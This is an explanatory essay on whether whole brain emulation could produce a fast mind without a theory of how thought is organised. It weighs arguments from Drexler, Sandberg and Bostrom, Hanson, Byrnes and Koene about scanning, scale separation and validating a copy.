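# Can brain emulation produce a fast mind without an understanding of how thought is organised?

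## Fast minds, brain copies and two kinds of understanding

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a mind in software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave much as the original brain did. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and the existing models of worm and fly brains still leave out details that probably matter, including much of the brain's chemistry.

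Advocates of brain emulation have long said that it could produce fast minds, because electronic parts switch far faster than nerve cells fire. Suppose that engineers had a complete map of somebody's brain, and hardware that could run the model a thousand times faster than the brain itself. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that they could make a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than that person without knowing how it thinks, since copying the parts takes no theory of the whole. Critics answer that the parts of a mind depend on one another's timing, or that without such a theory nobody could decide what to copy or check the result.

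### What "fast" means

A fast mind does the same thinking as the original mind in less time. Its speed-up factor, k, is how many times faster it runs. At k = 1,000, it does a year of thinking in a little under nine hours.

A fast mind is a narrower concept than a superior mind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could outdo people. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best at jobs that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

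A mathematician sped up 1,000 times (k = 1,000) finishes about two working years of work in a morning, but she may still not find a proof that would have eluded her for a lifetime at normal speed. A thousand mathematicians working at normal speed can check a thousand separate cases in the time one of them needs for a single case. They can do little to shorten an argument in which each step depends on the one before, so the fast mathematician finishes that kind of work sooner.

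A uniform speed-up multiplies the pace of every process in a mind by the same factor, while an unequal speed-up accelerates some processes more than others, such as memory but not vision. Researchers usually describe the speed of computer models by the real-time factor, which is computing time divided by the brain time simulated. A factor below 1 means faster than real time, so a speed-up of k = 1,000 corresponds to 0.001. Present human-scale models run far slower than real time. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University, with largely guessed wiring, that ran at 1/120 of real-time speed on 14,000 graphics processors, which is a real-time factor of 120.

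### What a copy would have to contain

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses and pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

The largest connectome of a whole brain is that of a male fruit fly. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, in the brain and nerve cord together. Researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and used AI and human proofreaders to join the images into one three-dimensional map, which took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. No comparable map exists for any mammal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons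 and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain at one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 cells out of roughly 16,000.

Even a perfect connectome would leave a lot out. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin, change how neurons or whole circuits respond, so the same wiring can behave differently from one hour to the next. Learning depends on plasticity, which is lasting change in neurons and their connections. Electron microscopes show little of the molecules behind either process. The "complete map" in the engineers' question therefore has to include much more than anything now called a complete map.

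*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report that grew out of a workshop at Oxford, gives the usual criterion for whether a model built from such a map is a copy of the brain or merely resembles it. It defines an emulation as a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties of the original system, whereas a simulation has only some of them. It adds that a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them.

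They give a stricter version in symbols. Let x(t) stand for the complete state of the brain at step t, and I for its inputs. The brain then follows a rule f and produces an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

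This standard is too demanding if read strictly, because tiny differences in a chaotic system grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, and even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's history would then be one that the brain might have had.

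The equations don't fix how much real time each step takes, and Sandberg and Bostrom expressly allow an emulation to run at a different speed from the original. But inputs must arrive at the matching steps, so a model that runs a thousand times faster needs sights and sounds delivered a thousand times faster too.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

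The difficulty in applying the definition is deciding which details are "relevant". Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor, but ignores the voltages in its circuits. This works because the computer's logic does not depend on the fine detail of its currents. Scale separation is the hypothesis that brains have a similar cut-off, meaning a size below which a modeller can summarise or ignore detail and still reproduce the brain's behaviour. Lasers have such a cut-off, since physicists can predict the beam's behaviour without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect.

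Nobody yet knows where the cut-off lies, if there is one. Zanichelli and colleagues set a demanding minimum for a model to count as an emulation. The model must have an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, several interacting neuromodulator systems, neurons divided into compartments, and timing down to microseconds. A model that met all these requirements could still be a poor copy of the brain, because accuracy is a separate question.

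### How a mind organises its work

A mind's cognitive architecture is how it divides its work among functions such as perception, memory, learning and choice, and how those functions work together. Psychologists and computer scientists also use the term for their theories of this arrangement.

The Common Model of Cognition, an evolving consensus among researchers about what a humanlike mind must contain, offers one account of how a person reads "Where are your keys?" and answers "On the kitchen table." *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) describes how perception sends its results to working memory, which holds the person's current situation and goals. In this example, those are the question and the intention to answer it. Procedural memory, the store of skills, tests those contents and selects a single action, in this case a search of declarative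 memory, the store of facts and experiences. The location of the keys then enters working memory, a later cycle selects the act of speaking, and motor control produces the words.

Each cognitive cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in humans, according to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025). Much of the processing within and between modules happens in parallel, but behaviour is sequential, and longer tasks such as planning consist of many repetitions of the same cycle. A uniform 1,000-fold speed-up would shorten the cycle to 50 microseconds without changing the sequence.

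The Common Model is one of several theories, and its rivals differ from one another in basic ways. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) compares a number of them. ACT-R, a long-established architecture built from if-then rules, applies one rule at a time, while 4CAPS applies every rule that fits. Connectionist architectures pass numerical activity through networks of simple units instead of using such rules.

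Cognitive scientists generally describe the kind of knowledge these theories offer using the three levels of explanation in Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The top level concerns what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition fits our idea of a fair bill (the order of the goods should not change the total, for instance). The middle level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them, such as starting from the right and carrying. The bottom level concerns the wheels or transistors that carry out the procedure. Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely. For example, a child using a pencil may follow the same procedure as an electronic till.

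A connectome belongs to the bottom level. Cognitive architectures sit mainly in the middle, and Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, see them as a bridge between the other two levels. The two researchers doubt that anyone can work out the higher levels from the bottom one alone. For example, many brain-imaging and brain-damage studies of reasoning have implicated a complicated set of frontal and parietal regions without settling which psychological theory of reasoning is right. But those methods are coarse, and a full record of every neuron might do better.

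### Running what nobody can read

Component knowledge means knowing how each kind of part responds to its inputs and how the parts connect. Organisational understanding means knowing what the parts do together and why that arrangement produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom make nearly the same distinction, between "detail knowledge" and "functional understanding", and call the two logically separate. The aim of reverse engineering, in the sense relevant here, is to understand the brain's functions and algorithms well enough to rewrite them in another form, which requires organisational understanding.

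People can know exactly how a computer carries out each instruction in a program without knowing how the program as a whole works. Suppose a program finds the factors of very large numbers, but its author has died, the source code is lost, and nobody can decompile the file (turn its machine instructions back into readable code). The owner can still copy the file and run it faster on a faster processor without any idea of the method it uses. The processor does have to carry out each instruction exactly as specified, and in this case knowledge of the components is perfect.

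Something close to this has happened with a real chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) worked with a simulated copy of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had stripped the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator built from this map could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

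Jonas and Kording then studied the copy as neuroscientists study brains. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found 186 whose loss stopped exactly one of the three games. Those transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. None of the other methods recovered the organisation that engineering students learn from a textbook, even though the map was good enough to run the games.

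Making the copy took some knowledge of how people design such chips, because the photographs missed a layer and the team had to infer another 1,018 transistors from the layout of the circuit. The copy was also slow. It ran at about 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the original ran at over a million in the Atari.

A brain may differ from both the file and the chip in ways that matter. The 6502 has one physical type of transistor, with three terminals and predictable behaviour. Jonas and Kording point out that a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, a similar diversity of proteins at each synapse, and several sources of randomness. The brain has no published instruction set, and present methods cannot determine from a slice of dead tissue how a neuron responds to its inputs. Plasticity also alters a brain continually, whereas a program file stays the same while it runs. Anyone can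 test the mystery program by multiplying the factors back together, but there is no equally simple test for a mind.

Most of these differences appear to be gaps in component knowledge. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether researchers could fill these gaps without also learning how the brain organises thought. Sandberg and Bostrom think that some functional understanding is required, but not much.

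### Four separate questions

"Could engineers make a fast mind without understanding it?" runs together several problems that can have different answers.

One problem is making the copy, which requires knowing which details belong in the model, how to measure them, and how to tell a good copy from a bad one. It would arise even if the model ran at the same speed as a living brain.

Speeding up the copy raises two further questions. One is whether a system of many interacting processes still behaves the same way when all of them, or only some, run faster. The other is what happens when the faster system interacts with a body and a world that still run at normal speed.

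A builder who does not know which details matter may have to compute all of them. That could make the copy more expensive in hardware and electricity, even if it still worked. The 6502 simulator ran the games correctly, but too slowly for anyone to play them for long.

The last question is whether the result would remain the same kind of mind. This includes psychological questions, such as whether it would remember, learn and choose as the original person did. It also includes consciousness and personal identity, which Sandberg and Bostrom list among the possible standards of success but set aside as too poorly understood to assess.

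## The argument that a brain can be copied without a theory of thought

Drexler (2006) gives an early version of the copying argument in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the updated edition of a book first published in 1986. Writing a program with human abilities would take new insights into psychology, and nobody can say when those will arrive. Drexler thought that copying a brain avoids this forecasting problem because it takes no new insight into the nature of thought.

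Drexler imagined machines the size of viruses studying a brain cell by cell, and molecule by molecule where necessary. Neurons are complex, but he judged them simple enough for a person to understand and an engineer to imitate. Once neurobiologists had learned how neurons work, engineers could build faster devices that interact in the same way, and connect them in the brain's pattern. If they got every part right, including how the parts fit together, the whole would be right too. It would also think about a million times faster, by his rough estimate, because its parts would work faster. He compared the process with a compiler, which translates a program from one computer language into another without understanding it, and with a photocopier, which reproduces words without reading them.

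Drexler realised that a synapse is more complicated than a switch, because it changes its response to signals, and over time synapses form and disappear. He pictured each artificial synapse with its own tiny computer, which would direct molecular machinery to rebuild the synapse in response to neural activity. He expected such a device, with "the right programming", to behave almost exactly like a brain. Researchers would first have to discover the rules by which real synapses change, since the programming would have to include them. These rules describe the brain's parts, so Drexler can require them and still hold that the engineers need no theory of thought.

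Drexler also argued that no one could fully understand a brain. Even if everybody on Earth watched a single brain, each person would have to follow tens of thousands of active synapses at once. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could track a brain in full detail, but it has little to do with understanding how a brain is organised. Engineers understand phones without following every transistor, because they know what the larger units do and how those units fit together.

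### A database and local rules

Sandberg and Bostrom propose a similar hypothesis. They suggest that to emulate a brain, builders need a database of all the necessary low-level information about it, and the local rules that change its state from one moment to the next. A rule is local if what a part does next depends only on its own state and the signals that reach it. Builders needn't know why a particular piece of cortex is structured as it is. On this view, researchers might know every component and interaction without any insight into how these produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom accept, however, that builders would need some functional understanding in practice.

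Their example is coherent oscillation, in which large groups of neurons fire in a shared rhythm. One theory is that this rhythm binds separate features, such as the colour and shape of a cup, into a single whole. Suppose the theory is right and the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections. Then a correct and complete model of those properties will oscillate too, even if its builders know nothing about binding.

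The argument depends heavily on the model being "correct and complete". Some neurons connect through gap junctions, small channels that let electric current pass directly between cells and help them fire together. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions among the features whose importance researchers still understand poorly. A model without them might lose the rhythm of this joint firing, and builders who knew nothing about binding would have no reason to look for that rhythm.

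No database can record everything about a brain, so the hypothesis depends on scale separation, a cut-off below which detail stops mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where it might lie. At the synapse, a simple model of how signals pass and connections strengthen might replace the detailed chemistry. At a finer scale, a model might track the concentration of each chemical rather than individual molecules. They think a cut-off above the single neuron, at small columns of cortical cells, is less likely. They also cite evidence that stimulating individual neurons can influence sensory decisions, so a model that averaged over groups of neurons might miss details that affect behaviour.

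Their roadmap divides models into eleven levels, from high-level modules like those in classic AI down to quantum interactions within molecules. In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, the consensus was for levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire pulses, and level 6 adds the electrical state of each cell's compartments and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the choice of level as an open empirical question.

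The level also determines how much the builders have to understand. To model a brain as a set of modules, they would need to know what each brain region computes, which is close to a full theory of thought. At lower levels they can rely on biophysics, chemistry and eventually basic mechanics, but the simulation needs far more computation. Builders can therefore make up for not knowing how the brain is organised by modelling it in more detail, if they can take the necessary measurements and have enough computing power.

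Sandberg and Bostrom judge success by a ladder of achievements:

| Rung | Achievement | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at a given scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A combination of the two, with an entry for each object in the brain |
| 3 | Functional emulation | A model with basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of sleep |
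| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social-role emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

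The first three rungs store information but do not yet emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that, at some level of detail, a good enough parts list and scan make the higher rungs reachable. Engineers who want a fast worker need only reach rung 6a, which may not require any particular person's memories, while those who want a fast version of a particular person must reach at least rung 5.

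### Cells as signal processors

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson supposed that scientists identify small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and learn how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. Models of these units would only have to be good enough that, together, they respond to inputs with the same sort of outputs as the brain. Hanson thought that such models should exist, because physics works locally and brain states are stable under small disturbances, but that they might be hard to find.

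Robin Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". In a talk about the book, he said that combining good enough models of every kind of brain cell with a good enough scan of a particular brain would produce a model with that brain's input-output behaviour. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals, not why this works at higher levels of organisation.

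Hanson's main addition is a reason to expect scale separation in brains. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that a signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. A hearing aid, for instance, must make certain sounds louder however its atoms jiggle. To do this, it must shield its signals from nearly all its other physical properties. Natural selection has put brains under the same pressure, whereas nothing has selected the weather for reliability. Brains should therefore have a fairly simple description in terms of signals. As evidence, Hanson notes that people can take a knock on the head, or moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons), and still do most jobs.

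This makes a workable level of detail more likely, but it doesn't show what that level is, and Hanson admits that nobody knows how many signals matter. The evidence from knocks and drugs is also weaker than it looks. A brain that has been knocked still has the processes that keep it stable, such as those that adjust synapses when neurons fire too much or too little. A model that leaves out some of these processes has a permanent fault, and may have lost its means of recovering from other faults. Drugs do change how people behave. Hanson answers that an em equivalent to a person on mild drugs would still be a useful worker, which is fair for rung 6a but less so for rung 5.

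The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2012) that Hanson's "standard theories" of minds as signal processors are tautologies. Caplan has a point if a signal processor is anything with inputs and outputs, because a storm would then count as one. Hanson's argument depends on a narrower meaning: a system that design or selection has shaped to keep its signals separate from everything else. How well neurons fit that description is a factual question.

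### The shared argument, premise by premise

These writers differ in their aims, but their arguments have the same steps:

1. What a brain does depends only on its parts, their states and the relations between them.
2. There is a workable level of detail, below which a model can summarise or ignore what happens and still behave like the brain.
3. Researchers can measure a particular brain at that level.
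4. They can learn how the parts behave one kind at a time, without knowing what the parts do together.
5. A model with the correct parts, in the correct states and with the correct connections, behaves like the whole brain.

If all five premises are true, engineers can copy a brain without a theory of thought. The argument for a fast copy also needs the premise that the model behaves the same way when its parts run faster. The core of the argument has hardly changed since the 1980s. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise describe reproducing the input-output behaviour of single cells and then connecting them using microscopy data.

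Premise 1 is the least controversial. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defends it by noting that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. He points out that even Roger Penrose, who denies that ordinary computation can reproduce human thought, allows that the brain is a mechanism of some kind.

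Chalmers's argument from emulation to AI has only three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and an emulation of it would be an AI. He supports the second partly by saying that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, down to the smallest scale. In principle, that would make a cut-off unnecessary. But nobody has a practical way to scan or simulate a brain particle by particle, so anyone building an emulation has to rely on premises 2, 3 and 4 of the longer argument instead, and those might turn out to require a theory of how the brain works.

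The online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates the tasks in premises 3 and 4. A scan supplies something like the weights of an artificial neural network, while a functional model supplies the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. The essay estimates that a human brain's 170 trillion synapses, at about 100 bits each, would fill roughly two petabytes, but this data would be useless without the rules.

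Premise 4 would be hopeless if every neuron followed its own rules. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* quotes the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung on a possible solution. Neurons of the same type generally have the same electrical behaviour, presumably because they have the same distribution of ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. Researchers could therefore list the brain's neuron types and build one model for each. This would reduce the work, though perhaps by less than one would hope, since the male fruit fly's connectome has only about 14 neurons per type. The scan would also have to capture what each neuron has learned, because that can't be inferred from its type.

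Premise 5 is nearly true by definition if "correct" means correct in every respect. Real models will contain errors, and the writer Timothy Lee argues in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* that these would be fatal, because small inaccuracies in each model neuron would grow into large ones across the brain, as they do in weather forecasts. If so, an emulation couldn't predict what a particular person will do next month. But a weather model that no longer matches the real storms can still produce realistic weather, and an emulation might similarly remain a plausible version of the person. Systematic errors seem more dangerous to me than errors that grow in this way.

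Errors that push every neuron of one type in the same direction do not average out and could leave the model with something like permanent seizures.

In a second post, *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee (2011) added that knowing all the parts of a system may not make it possible to compute how the whole behaves. His example was protein folding, where biologists knew the components and much of the chemistry but could not generally predict a protein's final shape. The AI system AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins accurately, which weakens the example. But AlphaFold learned from known structures and does not follow the folding process step by step, so its success does little to help someone who wants to emulate a brain from its parts.

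### Photocopiers, compilers and artificial ears

Drexler's photocopier supports premise 3, since it copies a page without understanding the words. The analogy assumes premise 2, because the designers of photocopiers already knew that people read pages by eye, so the machine had to preserve dark marks on a light background and could ignore the paper's fibres and the ink's chemistry. The same choice can be wrong for other objects. A photocopied banknote has the right words but is worthless, because a real one also depends on its watermark, paper and inks. The analogy doesn't support premises 4 and 5, because the marks on a page don't have to interact.

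A compiler is a closer match, because its output has to run. The analogy supports premise 5, because if a compiler translates every instruction correctly, the whole program works, whatever the program is for. But it assumes premises 2 and 4, because the people who write compilers know exactly what each instruction does in both languages. Hanson himself argued in 1994 that moving a program to a new machine requires knowledge of its programming language, but not of how the program works. For a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of its cells, which nobody has fully described.

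Hanson prefers to compare brain emulation with the emulators that run old computers' software on new machines. This comparison also supports premise 5. Lee replies that emulators work because computers' designers specify which details matter, whereas brains have no specification. He is right that the analogy assumes premise 2, but a specification isn't strictly necessary. The simulated 6502 chip ran its games after a team had traced its transistors from photographs, although the team already knew that they were transistors and that they worked as switches.

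Artificial ears, which about 200,000 people had when Hanson wrote his blog post, work without reproducing most of the physical detail of a natural ear. They support premise 2, at least for one organ. But as Lee pointed out, engineers built a different device to do the same job, rather than scanning an ear and copying its parts. They had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals. Their method was reverse engineering, which brain copying would avoid, so the example depends on the kind of functional knowledge that, according to premise 4, builders can do without.

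Lee also argued that finding the brain's key signals, as Hanson proposes, already requires understanding in some detail how the brain works. Hanson replied that he meant only decent signal-processing models of each cell type, which is knowledge of components. This answer succeeds if researchers can identify which of a cell's properties are signals by studying that cell alone, but sometimes they may not be able to. For example, whether the exact timing of a neuron's pulses matters, or only their rate, depends on what the receiving cells do with them. Researchers could also study the receiving cells, and then the cells those affect, but by that point they would be studying circuits rather than components.

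Sandberg and Bostrom note that a one-to-one material copy of a brain would appear to meet every criterion on their ladder, except perhaps personal identity. Its makers would not have to decide which details were relevant, because they would copy them all. But the copy would think at ordinary human speed. To get a faster mind, engineers have to move the brain's pattern into a different material and choose which of the brain's properties to carry over.

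## What builders must know to make a copy and test it

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who studies what particular brain circuits are for, doubts that anyone can characterise a brain's parts properly without knowing what they do together. In 2023 he gave eight reasons, most of them mechanisms that he thinks builders would miss or get wrong unless they already knew what the mechanisms were supposed to achieve.

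### Deciding what to measure

Byrnes's best example comes from nursing rats. While a mother's pups suckle, neurons in her hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire together in a burst every five minutes or so. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, and her mammary glands then release milk. In the 1970s, Wakerley and Lincoln first studied how these neurons respond to suckling, according to *Beyond lactation*, a 2026 review. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody had a model that produced the bursts from the properties of individual neurons until 2008.

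Rossoni, Feng and colleagues built that model, described in *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network* (2008), from about 30 years of data. In the textbook picture, a neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them out through a single long fibre, the axon. Oxytocin neurons also release oxytocin from their dendrites, which lie side by side in bundles of three to eight. Oxytocin from one cell excites its neighbours, which then release more. The cells also produce endocannabinoids, chemicals that weaken the signals coming in. In the model, the neurons do not fire in bursts until suckling has "primed" the dendrites, which makes their stores of oxytocin available for release.

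With 48 neurons and 12 bundles, the model fired bursts of 50 to 70 pulses about every four minutes, much as the cells do in a living rat. Tissue kept alive in a dish had mostly not produced such bursts. Researchers who studied these neurons only in a dish, one type at a time, would probably never have seen their most important behaviour.

Byrnes points out that it is easy to say what these neurons do. They release a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling. Researchers took decades to reproduce that behaviour with a model of the parts, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to explain and the neurons are unusually easy to reach. Builders who copied a brain without functional knowledge would have neither advantage for most of its circuits.

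The example also gives the other side a little support. Once the model had the right parts, the bursts emerged without anyone programming them in, as Sandberg and Bostrom expect coherent oscillations to do. But Rossoni and colleagues had fine-tuned the model's parameters to match the timing of real pulses within and between bursts. Builders who didn't know about the bursts could have done this only if they happened to have recordings from a nursing rat.

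Some neurons respond to events that happened hours earlier. A rat that feels sick after eating something new will avoid that taste in future, even if the nausea starts hours later. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, found that the rat keeps two parallel traces of a new taste. The strong trace lasts about three hours and depends on a particular chain of receptors and enzymes in the insular cortex. The weak trace lasts up to eight hours and forms only if the strong one does, but doesn't need that chain to persist. Byrnes worries that experimenters who assume a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would collect data that make no sense.

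An emulated office worker could manage without taste aversions, but Byrnes suspects that other slow processes matter for ordinary thinking. For instance, it seems easier to use an idea one was thinking about three hours ago than one that hasn't come to mind since yesterday. He has no firm evidence for a mechanism behind this, so it is a guess about what builders might miss.

His example from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, is anatomically stranger but less worrying. At most synapses, one neuron signals to one other. In a "synaptic triad", an axon from the eye contacts both a relay neuron and the dendrite of a nearby inhibitory neuron, and that dendrite then inhibits the same relay neuron. The dendrite works as an output as well as an input. *Organization of primate amygdalar–thalamic pathways for emotions* (2020) describes 21 of these triads in electron microscope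 images. *A connectomic approach to the lateral geniculate nucleus* reports triads at most of the synapses between the eye's output neurons and the relay neurons, and says microscopists can easily recognise them in rodents, cats and primates. Builders with a good scan would therefore find the triads even if they knew nothing about vision, but they would still have to discover how the unusual dendrite responds to its inputs.

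Byrnes uses oddities like this to question how much work copying would save. Copiers must characterise each type of low-level part, such as each type of neuron, while reverse engineers must understand each functional circuit. Copying looks attractive if there are far fewer types of part than circuits, because then the brain consists of many different machines made from a few standard parts. Byrnes suspects that the two numbers are about the same. He thinks there can't be more than a few thousand circuits, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and those genes have to build the rest of the body too.

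The male fruit fly's connectome, with its thousands of neuron types, suggests that N can be large. But anatomists distinguish many of these types by their shape and connections, and two types that look different may follow the same electrical rules. The fly also casts some doubt on Byrnes's limit on M. Flies build all these types with fewer genes than people have, so a modest number of genes can evidently produce a lot of variety.

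Comparing N with M also leaves out how hard each item is. A laboratory can measure the responses of each cell type by the same procedure and automate part of the work. Working out what a circuit is for may take a new idea each time. Byrnes estimates that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, reverse engineering those regions alone would take centuries.

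Neuromodulators make a circuit harder to explain even when researchers know its complete wiring. Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, asked what else researchers need to know to explain how small invertebrate circuits with known connections work. They stressed how individual neurons behave over time, parallel circuits, and neuromodulation. The vertebrate retina has the same features, which suggests that they are general.

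*Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (Diao, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) describes how a developing fruit fly sheds its old outer layer through a fixed sequence of behaviour. Several chemicals, which the fly releases one after another, control the sequence. They act as hormones in the body and as neuromodulators in the brain. A diagram of the fly's synapses would look the same throughout, although the network's activity changes as each chemical arrives.

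Builders could also map the brain's chemistry. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) partly did this for a worm in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used data on which genes each neuron expresses to infer which cells send and receive particular neuromodulators. They needed no theory of how worms make decisions to gain this knowledge of the components.

Builders must also know what a receptor does in the cells that have it. Many neuromodulators act through receptors that set off a chain of reactions inside the cell. Byrnes notes that such a chain can do almost anything, over almost any length of time. It may switch genes on, alter how much of some other chemical the cell makes, or change the rules by which synapses strengthen. Builders would have to work out these effects by experiment for every type of neuron that has the receptors, which is a lot of work but still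 work on components.

A different problem is that model circuits with widely different parameters can produce rhythms that are almost impossible to tell apart. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) found this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, when they simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives rhythmic gut movements in crabs and other crustaceans. The versions differed in the strengths of their synapses and the electrical properties of their cells.

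In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich doubted that a database of models could settle how much real circuits vary. But later modelling has also found that circuits with widely different parameters can behave alike. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of simulated circuits whose cells all fired in the same order and with similar timing. Seven of the circuits' 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values.

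If many settings work, builders don't have to measure each one exactly, but the settings have to work together. A builder who measures one property in one animal and a second property in another may end up with a combination that would have failed in either. A 2025 modelling study is titled *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. If that result holds for other circuits, the brain tolerates errors in its synapses better than errors in the electrical properties of its cells, but a connectome records mainly the synapses.

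Builders could find out by experiment which details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest starting with a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. Builders would need to know only that removing a detail made a difference, not why. But this method requires a very detailed model that already works, and builders who have left out something like the priming of oxytocin cells don't have one. They can keep adding candidate details, but there are a huge number of them, and neuroscientists narrow them down mainly by knowing what a circuit is for. So Byrnes's objection still bears on how long the search would take, but it doesn't show that the search needs a theory of thought.

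### Telling a good copy from a bad one

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, has changed his mind about how much its builders must understand. In 2014 he told MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, that he agreed builders don't need a total understanding of the brain. His preferred method was system identification, in which researchers record the signals entering and leaving a small piece of brain and find a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. He cited as proof of principle Ted Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus, an artificial replacement for part of a brain region important for memory.

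Koene already saw that researchers have to know which signals matter, as someone studying an unknown chip must know to record its voltages and ignore its heat. He also saw that the results would be hard to check if researchers chose small pieces of tissue arbitrarily, presumably because nobody knows what an arbitrary piece of brain should do. He said that more understanding "certainly helps with validation".

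In a later podcast interview, Koene went further and called the view he used to emphasise "a bit naïve". It assumes that the builders have collected the right data, converted it into the right parameters and put those into the right kind of model. Each step needs testing. To test a model of a human hippocampus, builders have to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works. They can ask whether the model matches one particular person's hippocampus only after it has passed as a hippocampus. Koene still holds that builders needn't understand everything about that person, but he now thinks they must understand a great deal about human brains.

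Sandberg and Bostrom conceded for similar reasons that builders need some functional understanding. They argued that theories help builders recognise which data are relevant, and that nobody can test a simulation without some grasp of higher-level phenomena. Koene seems to want more of this understanding than they do.

Neuroscientists know that the hippocampus produces characteristic rhythms during sleep, and that people with severe damage to it have great trouble forming new memories of events. Builders could check a model against both facts without knowing how the hippocampus contributes to reasoning. Such facts go beyond component knowledge, because they concern large numbers of cells working together. But they only describe what healthy tissue does, and people can collect many of them without learning why the arrangement of cells produces thought.

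Some tests require no knowledge of neuroscience from the judges. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal such as a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation responds as the animal learned to. For a person, the extreme case is a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original try to tell that person's answers from the emulation's.

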